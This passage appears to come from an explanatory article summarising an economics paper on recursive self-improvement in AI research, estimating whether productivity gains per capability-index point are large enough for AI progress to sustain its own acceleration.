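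The table at the start of this section suggests that the cheapest option would reveal little about the ceiling on output. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour raises output 1.40 times if the ceiling is 32 times current output and 1.41 times if there is no ceiling, a difference too small for a manager to detect. A hundred times the labour raises output 6 times with that ceiling and 10 times without one. Only AI agents make an experiment of that size affordable, but they would have to be good enough to do the work of the researchers they supplement.

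### How strong the feedback is now

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* partly to find out whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They study a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems then find better algorithms faster. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

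Algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assume that tripling research effort eventually triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must about triple research effort, so each point must increase it by roughly 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

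The economists estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, which is a fourfold gain spread over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, while AI probably gave little or no gain in early 2025, when scores were 16 points lower. At 9% per point, seven points multiply research effort by about 1.8 instead of 3, so the loop weakens with each cycle.

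That 9% could be too high, because the economists think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and engineering is only part of research. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over the same 16 points would be only 4% per point. But the 9% is an average, and the recent rate could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the rate would have been about 15% per point, enough to meet the condition.

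The threshold is just as uncertain. The economists list several estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress, covering different parts of AI development. The next table changes only this rate and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small scale) | 42% |
| 2.5× (pretraining, frontier scale) | 18% |
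| 3× (their main assumption) | 15% |
| 3.5× (all of AI development) | 13% |
| 10× (all of AI development) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Agents could also speed up only some parts of the work. In the paper's example, a program already runs at half its maximum efficiency, so nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit when a training run has two necessary steps and agents improve only one of them. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow down until someone improved the other step. Agents are most likely to cause these brief speedups where results are easy to check.

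The paper also treats greater ability as a substitute for more copies. Studies from 2023 imply that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as 15–30% more inference compute. Multiplying that percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running agents gives the gain in total research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, the company would have to spend about half of its research budget on agents if a point is worth 30% more compute, and all of it if a point is worth 15%.

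Companies haven't published what share of their research compute goes to running agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share used for its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but not how large it had become. A larger share strengthens the feedback only while extra agents keep finding improvements, and on the nanoGPT speedrun the agents' progress soon levelled off. Spending half of the budget on agents would also leave only the other half for salaries and experiments.
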